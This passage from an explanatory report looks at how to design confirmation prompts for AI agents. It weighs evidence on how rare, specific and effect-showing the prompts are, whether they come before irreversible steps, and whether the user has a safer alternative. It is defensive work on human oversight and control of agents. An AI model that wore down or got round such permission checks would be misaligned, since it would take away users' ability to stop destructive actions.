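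The evidence most strongly supports prompts that are rare, name a specific action and show its effects. Under the cost model, prompts should also come before a step the user cannot undo, and the user should have a practical alternative to approving. Researchers have directly tested only some of these conditions with AI agents.

| Condition | Why it should help | Tests with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | Repetition reduces attention | Mixed: Anthropic's results suggest that it helps, but Yan's do not |
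| Specific | Users can judge a named action and target | Yes: exact details raised the catch rate in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues |
| Shows effects | The danger may not appear in the command | Yes, for people judging requests in that experiment; YoloFS tested it only on agents correcting themselves |
| Before an irreversible step | The possible loss is largest there | No direct test of harm; Zhou and colleagues measured time |
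| Real alternative | Refusing costs less | No experiment varied the choices open to the user |

A system that asked for confirmation only before irreversible steps could show few prompts. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of agent actions are irreversible. If that rate applied to a developer whose agent runs 200 commands a day, fewer than two would need a prompt. But the harness would first have to recognise those commands, and a build script that deletes data looks the same before it runs as one that doesn't.

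A confirmation prompt needs a safer alternative because a user with a deadline who can only approve or abandon the task has a strong reason to approve. A better prompt might include the option to move files to a recoverable folder instead of deleting them, or to run a migration on a copy of the database first, so that the user could refuse the dangerous version of the action and still get the work done. In more than half of the responses that Wu and colleagues collected about granting agents more autonomy, respondents asked for agents whose actions are bounded, observable or reversible.
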